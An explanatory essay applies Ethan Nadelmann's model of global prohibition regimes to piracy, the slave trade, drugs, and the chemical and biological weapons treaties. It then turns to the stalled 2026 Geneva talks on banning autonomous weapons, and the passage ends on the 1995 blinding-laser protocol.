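# Nadelmann's Global Prohibition Regimes and the Prospects for an International AI Ban

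## What is a global prohibition regime, and when does one work?

A global prohibition regime is the combination of treaties, national criminal laws and policing through which most of the world's states outlaw an activity. Piracy, the slave trade and drug trafficking all fall under such regimes today, although governments once practised, licensed or taxed all of them. In *Global prohibition regimes*, published in *International Organization*, the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann (1990) tried to explain how these reversals happen and why some regimes nearly eliminate the activity they ban while others do not. He studied crimes that cross borders, from counterfeiting to the killing of endangered animals.

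Campaigners now propose worldwide bans on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) and on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). Nadelmann's argument is relevant to whether these bans could succeed, but applying it to weapons or AI extends it beyond the cases he examined.

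A norm is a shared standard of what states or people may and may not do. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, stress that a norm always carries an "ought", which is why a government that breaks one tends to justify its conduct. In the study of international politics, a regime consists of the rules, treaties, organisations and settled expectations of behaviour that develop around norms in a particular field.

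A moral entrepreneur is a person or group that campaigns to persuade others that an accepted activity is wrong and should be illegal. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medics and the wounded as neutral.

The global prohibition regimes in Nadelmann's article forbid an activity to officials and private persons alike, under both international law and domestic criminal law. A counterfeiter, for example, faces prosecution wherever the police catch him. Other international bans can bind governments without making anyone a criminal. If two states agree to limit their fleets and one builds too many ships, it has broken a treaty, and the other may protest, impose sanctions or build more ships of its own. Enforcement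 differs because a state can arrest a person but not another state. This difference also matters for the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, discussed later.

### Why states build these regimes

One of the two causes Nadelmann names is practical. Police lose their powers at the border, and an agreement between two countries leaves criminals free to move to a third. A slave ship could sail under another country's flag, and a drug refinery can move to another valley. Governments that want to suppress such a trade therefore need nearly all other governments to forbid it too.

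The other cause is moral and emotional. Nadelmann accepts that international regimes tend to reflect the economic and political interests of the strongest states, but he insists that motives unrelated to advantage also create and shape them. These include compassion, conscience and religious belief, but also fear, prejudice, paternalism and "the compulsion to proselytize", so he is not claiming that prohibition regimes are noble. Many rest on both humanitarian feeling and panic, and others on only one of these.

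Nadelmann also gives power a role in explaining which norms go global. The successful ones typically concern activities that cross borders, and he writes that they "mirror the criminal laws of states that have dominated global society". In practice, a moral entrepreneur first has to convert a strong state, such as Britain for the slave trade or the United States for drugs. Nadelmann returned to the subject with the political scientist Peter Andreas in *Policing the Globe* (2006). According to Phillip Smith's review in *Drug War Chronicle* (2007), they argue that the United States has largely been able to impose its criminal justice preferences on other countries, especially since the Second World War, and that this has made criminal law around the world more alike and more American.

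### The five stages

Nadelmann finds a common sequence of "four or five stages" in most of these regimes, and piracy went through the longest version. In the first stage, accepted activity, most societies regard the practice as legitimate under certain conditions and for certain people, and states are often its main practitioners. In sixteenth-century England, for example, Francis Drake plundered Spanish ships and ports, the Crown took a share, and Elizabeth I knighted him in 1581. Governments also licensed privateers, private ships whose commissions, called letters of marque, allowed their crews to capture enemy merchant ships in wartime and keep much of the proceeds. The same sailors often also raided ships without a licence in peacetime.

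In the second stage, legal scholars, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs redefine the activity as an evil, and governments find it harder to defend open involvement in it. Lawyers had long called pirates enemies of all mankind, and in the later seventeenth century states with growing merchant fleets had reason to treat them that way.

In stage three, supporters campaign for a ban by pressing all states to make the activity a crime and sign conventions against it. In stage four, they have largely succeeded. Criminal law and treaties prohibit the activity, and police or navies enforce the ban across much of the world. For piracy, the campaign and the enforcement overlapped. Britain gave colonial courts the power to try pirates locally, and its authorities hanged hundreds of them in the decade after 1716.

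Privateering lasted more than a century longer because governments at war still found it useful. It formally ended in 1856, when the powers that had just negotiated the end of the Crimean War declared in Paris that privateering "is, and remains, abolished". The Paris Declaration bound states and did not provide for punishing sailors. But it ended the licences that had distinguished privateers from pirates, so anyone who continued raiding could be prosecuted for piracy. The United States refused to sign because it had a small navy and had relied on privateers, though it commissioned none in its later wars. Britain had the most to gain from the ban because it had the world's largest merchant fleet, and self-interest explains much of this history.

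In the fifth stage, the activity nearly disappears, surviving only on a small scale and in obscure places. Only some regimes get this far. The regime against piracy did, though piracy has returned off coasts that no government polices well, such as Somalia's around 2010.

The slave trade is a harder case to explain, because Britain turned against a business it led. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, calculate that British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Middle-class Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement. Parliament abolished the British trade in two acts of 1806 and 1807, and many in Britain expected other nations to follow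 quickly.

For sixty years Britain cajoled, bribed and coerced the other slave-trading states, and it supplied nearly all of the warships that policed the ban on the trade. When a state agreed to stop, slavers sailed under another flag. Ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, compared with about 771,000 brought to the main importing regions in the 1790s. Kaufmann and Pape say the trade continued "almost unabated". That is a slight overstatement, since the numbers fell by roughly a third, but the ban had certainly not suppressed the trade.

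The slave trade ended through changes in the buying countries. France freed its slaves in 1848, and under British coercion Brazil began to enforce its own import ban in 1850 and Cuba did the same in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the reduction in the trade to direct British efforts. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, puts more weight on law and treats the treaties, which international and national courts enforced at different times, as essential to the result. The two accounts are reasonably compatible. Treaties gave British captains the right to search foreign ships and gave judges the power to condemn them, but the judges relied on the captains for most of their cases.

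### What the slave trade cost Britain

Nadelmann's claim that moral motives matter independently of interest is hard to test, because a government can find some advantage in almost any policy. Kaufmann and Pape approached the problem by adding up the material costs of Britain's campaign against the slave trade from 1808 to 1867. They asked whether it was a "costly international moral action", which they define as one that a state justifies on moral grounds and that, on balance, harms the material interests of its own citizens.

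They estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of their national product between 1975 and 1996. Britain's spending on the campaign itself, including ships, courts and diplomacy, came to only 0.05 per cent. Most of the cost was business that Britain gave up, including 0.55 per cent from the slave trade and the goods that supplied it, and 0.54 per cent from lower exports to the British West Indies. Higher sugar prices cost consumers another 0.24 per cent. About 5,000 Britons died, and disease was the main cause of death in the naval squadron with the heaviest losses. The campaign also contributed to war scares with the United States and Spain and to a short war with Brazil in 1850.

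The total depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. A lost export market is a cost only if Britain would have kept it, which is uncertain over sixty years. But even half that total would be about four times what rich countries later gave in untied aid.

Explanations of British abolition based on self-interest fit the evidence poorly. Kaufmann and Pape report that historians now consider the historian Eric Williams's 1944 thesis discredited. He argued that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline, so abolition served British capitalism. Britain might also have wanted to deny slave imports to competing sugar producers after giving them up itself. But by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press the remaining traders hard, the main economic effect of fewer slaves would have been higher prices for sugar and other tropical goods, which most of British society had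 nothing to gain from. Gwee and Tan's study of the votes on whether to end the naval patrols found that ideology was the dominant factor behind support for keeping them, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported in *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

The moral motive was real, but more parochial than Nadelmann's picture of campaigners who carry a cause across borders would suggest. In Kaufmann and Pape's account, transnational persuasion played almost no role. The abolitionists mainly wanted to root out corruption in English society, of which the slave trade was one example. They also needed luck in Parliament, where the parties were at several points so evenly matched that a mainstream faction had to adopt the abolitionists' cause to win their support. Kaufmann and Pape coin the term "saintly logroll" for this bargain. They suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never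 strong enough to make a country accept costs on this scale. They chose the British campaign because it is the most expensive moral effort in modern history, so it is good evidence that such efforts can happen but not of how often they will.

### Why drug prohibition stopped at stage four

While the Royal Navy was hunting slave ships off West Africa, Britain fought two wars against China that protected the opium trade. Drugs were then in stage one of Nadelmann's model. Missionaries and temperance campaigners later campaigned against the trade as an evil. The United States initiated an international commission, which met in Shanghai in 1909, and the first opium convention followed at The Hague in 1912. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, in *Change is Possible*, find that the regime concentrated on supply from the beginning, but that its key principle until 1961 was regulation rather than prohibition.

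The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs brought opiates, cannabis and other narcotics under one treaty. A 1971 convention added psychotropic substances, and a 1988 convention completed stage four by addressing illicit traffic and the criminal law against it. About two decades ago, the sociologist Harry Levine wrote in *The Independent Review* that every country in the world criminalised the production and sale of cannabis, cocaine and opiates, except for limited medical uses.

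Drug prohibition never reached stage five. An estimated 149 to 271 million people used illicit drugs in 2009, according to the commentary *Mexico's "ley de narcomenudeo" drug policy reform*. More recently, *Evaluating the Impact of Drug Regulation Stringency on Global Drug-Use Patterns* reported that substance use had risen 23 per cent over a decade and put the illicit trade at 320 to 500 billion dollars a year.

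Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of norms might count drug prohibition as a success because it spread through practically the whole world, even though people went on buying drugs. They divide the life of a norm into three stages: it emerges through persuasion, it "cascades" from state to state once a critical mass has adopted it (rarely fewer than a third of all states), and finally people take it for granted. Unlike Nadelmann, whose sequence ends with what people do, they end theirs with what people believe is proper, and they deliberately keep the strength of a norm separate from any change in behaviour.

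Nadelmann's explanation is enforceability, meaning how vulnerable an activity is to detection and suppression. Commitment and money matter, but Nadelmann argues that they cannot settle the outcome alone. On his account the nature of the crime has become the main thing that decides whether a regime reaches stage five, and new technology can make the same crime easier or harder to police. The closing pages of his article identify the traits that defeat enforcement. As a checklist, with drugs as the illustration, they are:

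1. **Few and common resources.** The activity needs little equipment or material, and what it needs is easy to get. A farmer can grow cannabis or opium poppies on a small plot with ordinary tools.
2. **Little expertise.** Almost anyone can learn to do it. Growing, carrying and selling drugs take no rare training, so the police can arrest a courier on Monday and find a replacement at work on Tuesday.
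3. **Easy concealment.** A shipment worth a great deal of money fits in a suitcase, and a user needs only a private room.
4. **No one to report the crime.** Buyer and seller both want the deal. Neither will call the police, who must go looking for offences that no victim brings to them.
5. **Strong demand.** Customers keep wanting the product and do not readily switch to something else, so each successful seizure raises the price and with it the reward for the next smuggler.

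Illicit drugs have all five traits. Piracy has hardly any, because it takes a ship, an armed crew and a port in which to sell the plunder, and the victims, their employers and their insurers all complain loudly. The Atlantic slave trade is a more instructive comparison, because demand was as strong as it has ever been for drugs and the captives had no court to appeal to. The physical scale of the business exposed the traders. They needed ocean-going ships, capital and coastal depots, and a ship with hundreds of people chained below deck was hard to disguise. Strong demand kept the trade going for decades after it was banned, but the ban eventually prevailed, so strong demand alone does not doom a prohibition.

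Counterfeiting, another of Nadelmann's cases, shows how technology can make an activity easier or harder to suppress. Everybody wants money, but forging it well takes skill and special materials. Governments can redesign their banknotes to require more of both, while each improvement in cheap printing weakens that protection.

The checklist has limits that matter when it is used outside policing. It does not weight the traits, so it cannot show how many of them a regime can survive. It also describes private offenders who hide from states. Governments that want the activity for themselves pose a separate problem, and Nadelmann recognises that states which refuse to conform can badly undermine a regime. Slavers, for example, could evade enforcement by changing flags only because there was always another country's flag to sail under.

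### The drug regime since 1990

A prohibition regime can last a long time even if it fails at its purpose. Andreas and Nadelmann predicted in 2006 that drug prohibition would persist despite its failures because governments value it as a symbol of moral disapproval. They thought open defection was highly unlikely in the near future. But they also remarked, as Smith notes, that the world consensus on cannabis was crumbling and that Bolivia, under a president friendly to coca growers, might challenge the treaty ban on the coca plant.

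The weak parts of the regime failed fairly soon. Bolivia left the 1961 convention in 2012 and rejoined a year later with a reservation that permits coca chewing. Uruguay legalised recreational cannabis sales in 2013 and Canada in 2018, though both remained parties to the convention, which limits the drug to medical and scientific purposes. The bans on heroin and cocaine have held almost everywhere, at least in law.

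None of this means that prohibition in general is hopeless. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, compares bans across many fields and warns that people who study only one form false beliefs about the others. Governments relax some prohibitions and keep adopting new ones, such as those on wildlife trafficking.

Nadelmann is not neutral on drugs. By the late 1980s he was already arguing for legalisation, on the grounds that criminal justice can do little to curb drug abuse and that prohibition causes many of the harms people blame on drugs. He later headed the Drug Policy Alliance, and Smith called him the most prominent advocate of drug reform in the United States. A sceptic could suspect that he drew up his list of traits that make a ban unenforceable with drug prohibition in mind. The list also classifies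 piracy and the slave trade correctly, though he knew how those cases had ended before he wrote it.

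## Do the bans on biological and chemical weapons fit the pattern?

Nadelmann does not include chemical or biological weapons among his cases, though disarmament scholars later applied his term to the ban on biological weapons. The bans may not fit his pattern, because governments outlawed poison gas by promising one another not to use it, and laws against private persons came decades later.

### Chemical weapons

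At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Nobody had yet developed such shells, so the declaration was a pre-emptive ban, meaning one agreed before the thing it prohibits exists or has been widely used. The American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that no one could yet prove the weapon cruel. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, records that 24 states signed, 92 per cent of those taking part. The declaration included no verification, meaning no way for parties to check that the others complied.

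The ban was narrowly worded and covered only wars between the parties. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile. That defence soon became irrelevant because both sides went on to fire huge numbers of gas shells. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the war and injured about a million.

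The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war and extended the ban to "bacteriological methods". It did not prohibit making or storing either weapon. Many states also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use the weapons first. Italy was a party when it sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935–36, as was Iraq when it gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds in the Iraqi town of Halabja in March 1988. According to SIPRI's *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020), the inadequate response to a state's use of chemical weapons on its own population was an important catalyst for a stronger treaty.

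That treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, came into force in 1997. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them, and it requires parties to destroy any they have. Each party declares its stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors check the declarations, watch the destruction and visit civilian plants that handle dangerous compounds. A party that suspects another of a violation can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

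Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. With that, the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes its members had declared. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention.

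### Biological weapons

The United States had a working biological arsenal when President Richard Nixon renounced it in November 1969. American officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little use on a battlefield. They act slowly, depend on the weather, and may infect the attacker's own side. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. It therefore lost little by giving up biological weapons, and a worldwide ban would keep a cheap means of mass killing away from poorer states.

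The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) describes it as the first attempt to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction under international law, but one that the great powers crippled with self-interested compromises.

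The most damaging omission from the Biological Weapons Convention was verification. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and the United States, which had already given up its own biological weapons, did not insist. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

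The Soviet Union was one of the three governments entrusted with the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. After signing, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. The truth came out through defectors from 1989 onwards and an admission by President Boris Yeltsin in 1992, not through the convention's own procedures.

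### How the treaties reach individuals

Both conventions connect to Nadelmann's pattern through their clauses on national law. Article IV of the biological convention obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities anywhere under its control, but leaves the method to the government. Article VII of the chemical convention is more explicit, requiring criminal laws that cover everyone on a state's territory and its citizens abroad. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required all UN members, including those outside the conventions, to forbid private groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On paper, this is stage four of Nadelmann's sequence, with treaties and criminal law in force across most of the world.

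Nine years earlier, Japan had discovered why such laws matter. On 20 March 1995, members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had built their own production plant and had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. Yet making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan. Parliament outlawed it within weeks of the subway attack, and the state later executed 13 members of the sect. This episode most closely resembles the cases Nadelmann studied, because the offenders were private individuals whom the police could catch once they had evidence and a law to enforce.

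Officials are much harder to prosecute. *Clear and Present Danger* lists sanctions and military force as the two existing ways to enforce the bans and considers criminal prosecution as a third. French judges tried this in 2023 by issuing an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, over sarin attacks. France's highest court annulled the warrant in 2025 because Assad was still head of state when the judges issued it.

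### Moral taboo or low usefulness?

Most states have kept both promises most of the time, and there are two main explanations. The political scientist Richard Price, who studied the history of the chemical weapons taboo in the 1990s, emphasises stigma. Governments came to treat the use of gas as "uncivilised", and Price attributes this in large part to historical accident and the power of the states that set the standard. States never applied that standard universally. Rutherford reports that the British delegate at The Hague in 1899 defended expanding bullets as necessary against "savages", and the standard did not protect Ethiopians from Italian gas.

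The alternative explanation is that states gave up weapons they did not much want. Masks protect trained soldiers from gas, and a change of wind can blow it back on the side that released it. Despite the horror it caused, gas accounted for only about one per cent of military deaths in the First World War. Rutherford argues similarly of the Hague declarations that most states that sign such bans give up nothing they need for their defence.

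Fear of retaliation complicates the comparison. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War but faced enemies with large gas stocks of their own. But Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot adequately explain the non-use of chemical weapons and that norms must be part of the explanation. The Pacific war supports their argument. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas, and American planners considered using it against Japanese soldiers in caves and bunkers, but the United States never did.

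Violations offer a rough test of both explanations. The worst attacks hit people who had little protection and could not retaliate in kind, such as Ethiopians, Kurdish townspeople and Syrians in rebel-held districts. Gas is useful against such targets, and the taboo did not prevent the attacks. But the governments responsible usually denied them, which would be odd if they thought of gas as just another weapon.

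After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides denied responsibility, governments and the press condemned the use of gas, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Later events weakened this argument. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, yet OPCW investigators concluded that its air force carried out further attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. A denial shows that a government recognises the norm, but it does little to protect people from attack, and the government risks little by making it unless somebody can prove it false.

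States therefore now also fight over efforts to prove who used chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN-backed body that had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The next year, the OPCW's members voted to let its staff identify the attackers. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, describes a network of governments, international organisations and private groups that now work together to identify users of chemical weapons and hold them to account.

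The war in Ukraine shows how slow this remains. The main evidence concerns CS, a tear gas that the convention allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories working separately found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The samples came from an incident on 20 September 2024, according to the OPCW (2025), which noted that Russia and Ukraine had accused each other of chemical attacks. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* explains that the OPCW's staff had no mandate to find out where the grenades came from.

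Ukraine then investigated the September incident itself, with OPCW help, and sent its findings to all 193 member states in November 2026. This was the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military, according to the Associated Press, as cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The evidence includes a video, posted by a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication, while the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards.

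The laboratory results are strong evidence that someone used CS. The case against Russia is weaker because it comes largely from Ukraine, including the count of more than 14,000 incidents since 2022. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story, adds some outside support, citing Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. Officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop the alleged use. Russia denies using illegal munitions.

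If the intelligence is right, even a tear gas has military value in trench warfare, and the ban has failed where breaking it is useful and the agent seems mild. This suggests that the two explanations complement each other. The great powers were willing to sign the chemical treaty because the weapons were of little use to them, so they gave up little. The taboo then gave governments more to lose from violations and led them to hide the ones they committed, but it did not prevent violations that a government badly wanted.

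Biological weapons complicate the argument from usefulness. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, but there has been almost no confirmed use by states since. Yet Soviet planners invested heavily in a weapon that American planners had judged nearly worthless. A weapon's usefulness depends partly on who is judging, so a ban that relies on governments seeing little use for the weapon can fail when one of them changes its mind.

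### What inspectors can find

Nadelmann's enforceability checklist gives different results for the two weapons.

| Trait that defeats enforcement | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Few and common resources | No for an arsenal, which takes tonnes of ingredients and special plants; partly for a small attack | Largely yes: a small culture can be grown in ordinary laboratory and vaccine equipment |
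| Little expertise | No | No, though technology is lowering the barrier |
| Easy concealment | Hard for an arsenal, easier for a small batch | Easy |
| No one to report the crime | Victims report use; production has no direct victim | The same, but an attack may look like a natural outbreak |
| Strong demand | Weak in most armies, stronger against unprotected enemies | Weak in most armies, but strong in the Soviet Union |

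The need for expertise has been a real obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo was well funded and recruited trained scientists, and it killed people with sarin, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. This obstacle may not last. In December 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

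By most of the checklist's criteria, the biological ban should be harder to enforce than the chemical ban, but armies have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones. Enforceability cannot explain that difference, which is probably due in large part to weak demand for biological weapons. The checklist does help explain how much outsiders can learn about hidden programmes.

Verification works best when a violation leaves measurable evidence with no innocent explanation. Chemical arsenals come fairly close to meeting this standard, because an army needs tonnes of agent, along with factories, filling lines and guarded stores. Inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out, and chemical residues can survive a clean-up. Because some ingredients have civilian uses, inspectors also visit ordinary industrial sites.

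A biological weapons programme can start from a vial of pathogen, so a government can destroy its cultures before an inspection and grow new ones afterwards. The fermenters that grow anthrax can also make vaccines or animal feed, and research on defences may require the same pathogens an attacker would use. An inspector may therefore find a laboratory capable of making a weapon without learning whether anyone intends to make one. This is a serious obstacle to verification, but regular access for inspectors would still make a programme the size of the Soviet one much harder to hide.

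The two treaties therefore leave different uncertainties about compliance. Declared chemical weapons have a verified total, so doubt centres on what states failed to declare. The Arms Control Association notes that the OPCW and many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks. No such total exists for biological weapons. Parties exchange information about their laboratories, but no inspectorate checks it. The US government has accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, which both deny. Because the convention has no independent body to settle the matter, the absence of proven violations is poor evidence of compliance.

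Rutherford observes that an undetected breach of a ban on biological weapons could threaten a country's security, unlike an undetected breach of a ban on bullets. By that reasoning, the Biological Weapons Convention needs verification more than most treaties do.

### The talks on verification in 2026

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention through declarations and site visits. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

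The current talks are in a working group that must report to a conference of the convention's parties in 2027. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. After the August 2026 session, the group had only five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science and technology, but they remained deeply divided over transfers of biological materials and know-how. Some states wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others defended their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

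In September 2025 President Donald Trump proposed a different route, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and pioneer an AI system to verify it. When the working group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026, Guterres told the delegates that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported.

AI could plausibly help search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. The political obstacle would remain, because governments would still have to agree on what data to hand over and whom to let in when the software flagged a laboratory.

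## Why is there still no treaty banning autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons choose their own targets, unlike remote-controlled drones, whose pilots pick each one. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) describes three levels commonly used to classify human involvement. A person "in the loop" controls the weapon manually, a person "on the loop" watches and can override it, and a person "out of the loop" has no part in the attack. Some weapons can already operate with people out of the loop, such as Israel's Harop, a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys it by crashing into it.

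Governments have long disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Bode and Huelss note that the American definition covers any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, while the British one requires a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". When they wrote, hardly any weapon could meet the British definition, so a ban based on it would have prohibited almost nothing. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards treaty talks.

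Nadelmann's article predates the campaign against autonomous weapons by two decades, so applying his five stages to the campaign extends his scheme. On that reading, the campaign has reached stage three, the push for a ban. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) recounts how scholars began warning about military AI in the early 2000s. The coalition now called Stop Killer Robots formed in 2013, and senior officials have since adopted its moral language. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the weapons "merciless", and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

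Nadelmann's model fits autonomous weapons imperfectly because the order of events is partly reversed. Pirates and slavers had worked openly for centuries before anyone campaigned against them, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons began by trying to ban them before armies used them. Time for such a ban is running out. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though armies have not yet deployed them widely.

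### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. It has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a legally binding ban. Bode and Huelss counted only 22 governments in favour of a ban in November 2017, and Rosert and Sauer counted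 30 in 2020. These figures are not strictly comparable, because supporting negotiations commits a government to less than supporting a ban, but the growth is still substantial.

Russia stopped the conference from formally starting. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and that the conference ended without adopting its agenda or rules of procedure. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that delegates talked informally all week to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats, cited by Stanciuc via Politico, said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding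 rules.

Russia and the United States, the main objectors, have both given reasons of principle. When the UN General Assembly took up its first resolution on the subject in 2023, Russia objected that the text "seeks to undermine what was created" under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). That argument is harder to believe after Russia kept the CCW from adopting an agenda. The United States told the CCW in 2018 that autonomous functions could spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. This is still an open question, but if it is true, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

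On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They avoided the word "negotiate", and Rauf says they dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. A group of government experts will report in 2028, and the instrument could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the legal advocacy group Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The experts' previous task was to draw up elements of an instrument, so the agreement is a small step forward.

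Votes in the General Assembly look far more favourable. The latest vote with a full published count was on 1 December 2025, when the Assembly adopted a resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted for the first resolution in 2023. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a resolution there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

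These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one and still resist binding rules in Geneva. The abstentions may be more revealing. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against that year's resolution, but China, India, Israel and Turkey abstained. So did Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, all of which have reason to fear the Russian army.

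### Why a minority can hold out

Most research on norms concentrates on the people who promote them. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, looks at their opponents, the "antipreneurs" who defend an established arrangement. They can try to block a change by denying that a problem exists and, if that fails, by attacking the proposed remedy, which is usually untested and therefore easy to criticise. Rules that require consensus or allow a veto act as "power-multipliers" for antipreneurs.

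Russia has used the first method. Rosert and Sauer report that it questioned whether the subject was ripe for discussion. The United States is closer to the second method, since it accepts that some guidance is needed but proposes voluntary guidelines instead of a treaty.

Bloomfield's main example, whaling, shows how much the voting rule matters. The International Whaling Commission sets its catch limits by a three-quarters majority. Opponents of whaling recruited friendly governments, membership rose from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the commission then voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Campaigners cannot win that way in the CCW, because Russia would still have a veto however many governments they recruited.

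Consensus cannot be the whole explanation, however, because governments have banned a weapon under the same rule before.

### Blinding lasers: a ban before use

In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such weapons widely, and Rosert and Sauer call the protocol a preventive ban. Sweden and Switzerland had begun pressing for a ban in 1986, but most governments then regarded the weapons as science fiction, and campaigners had no victims to show them.

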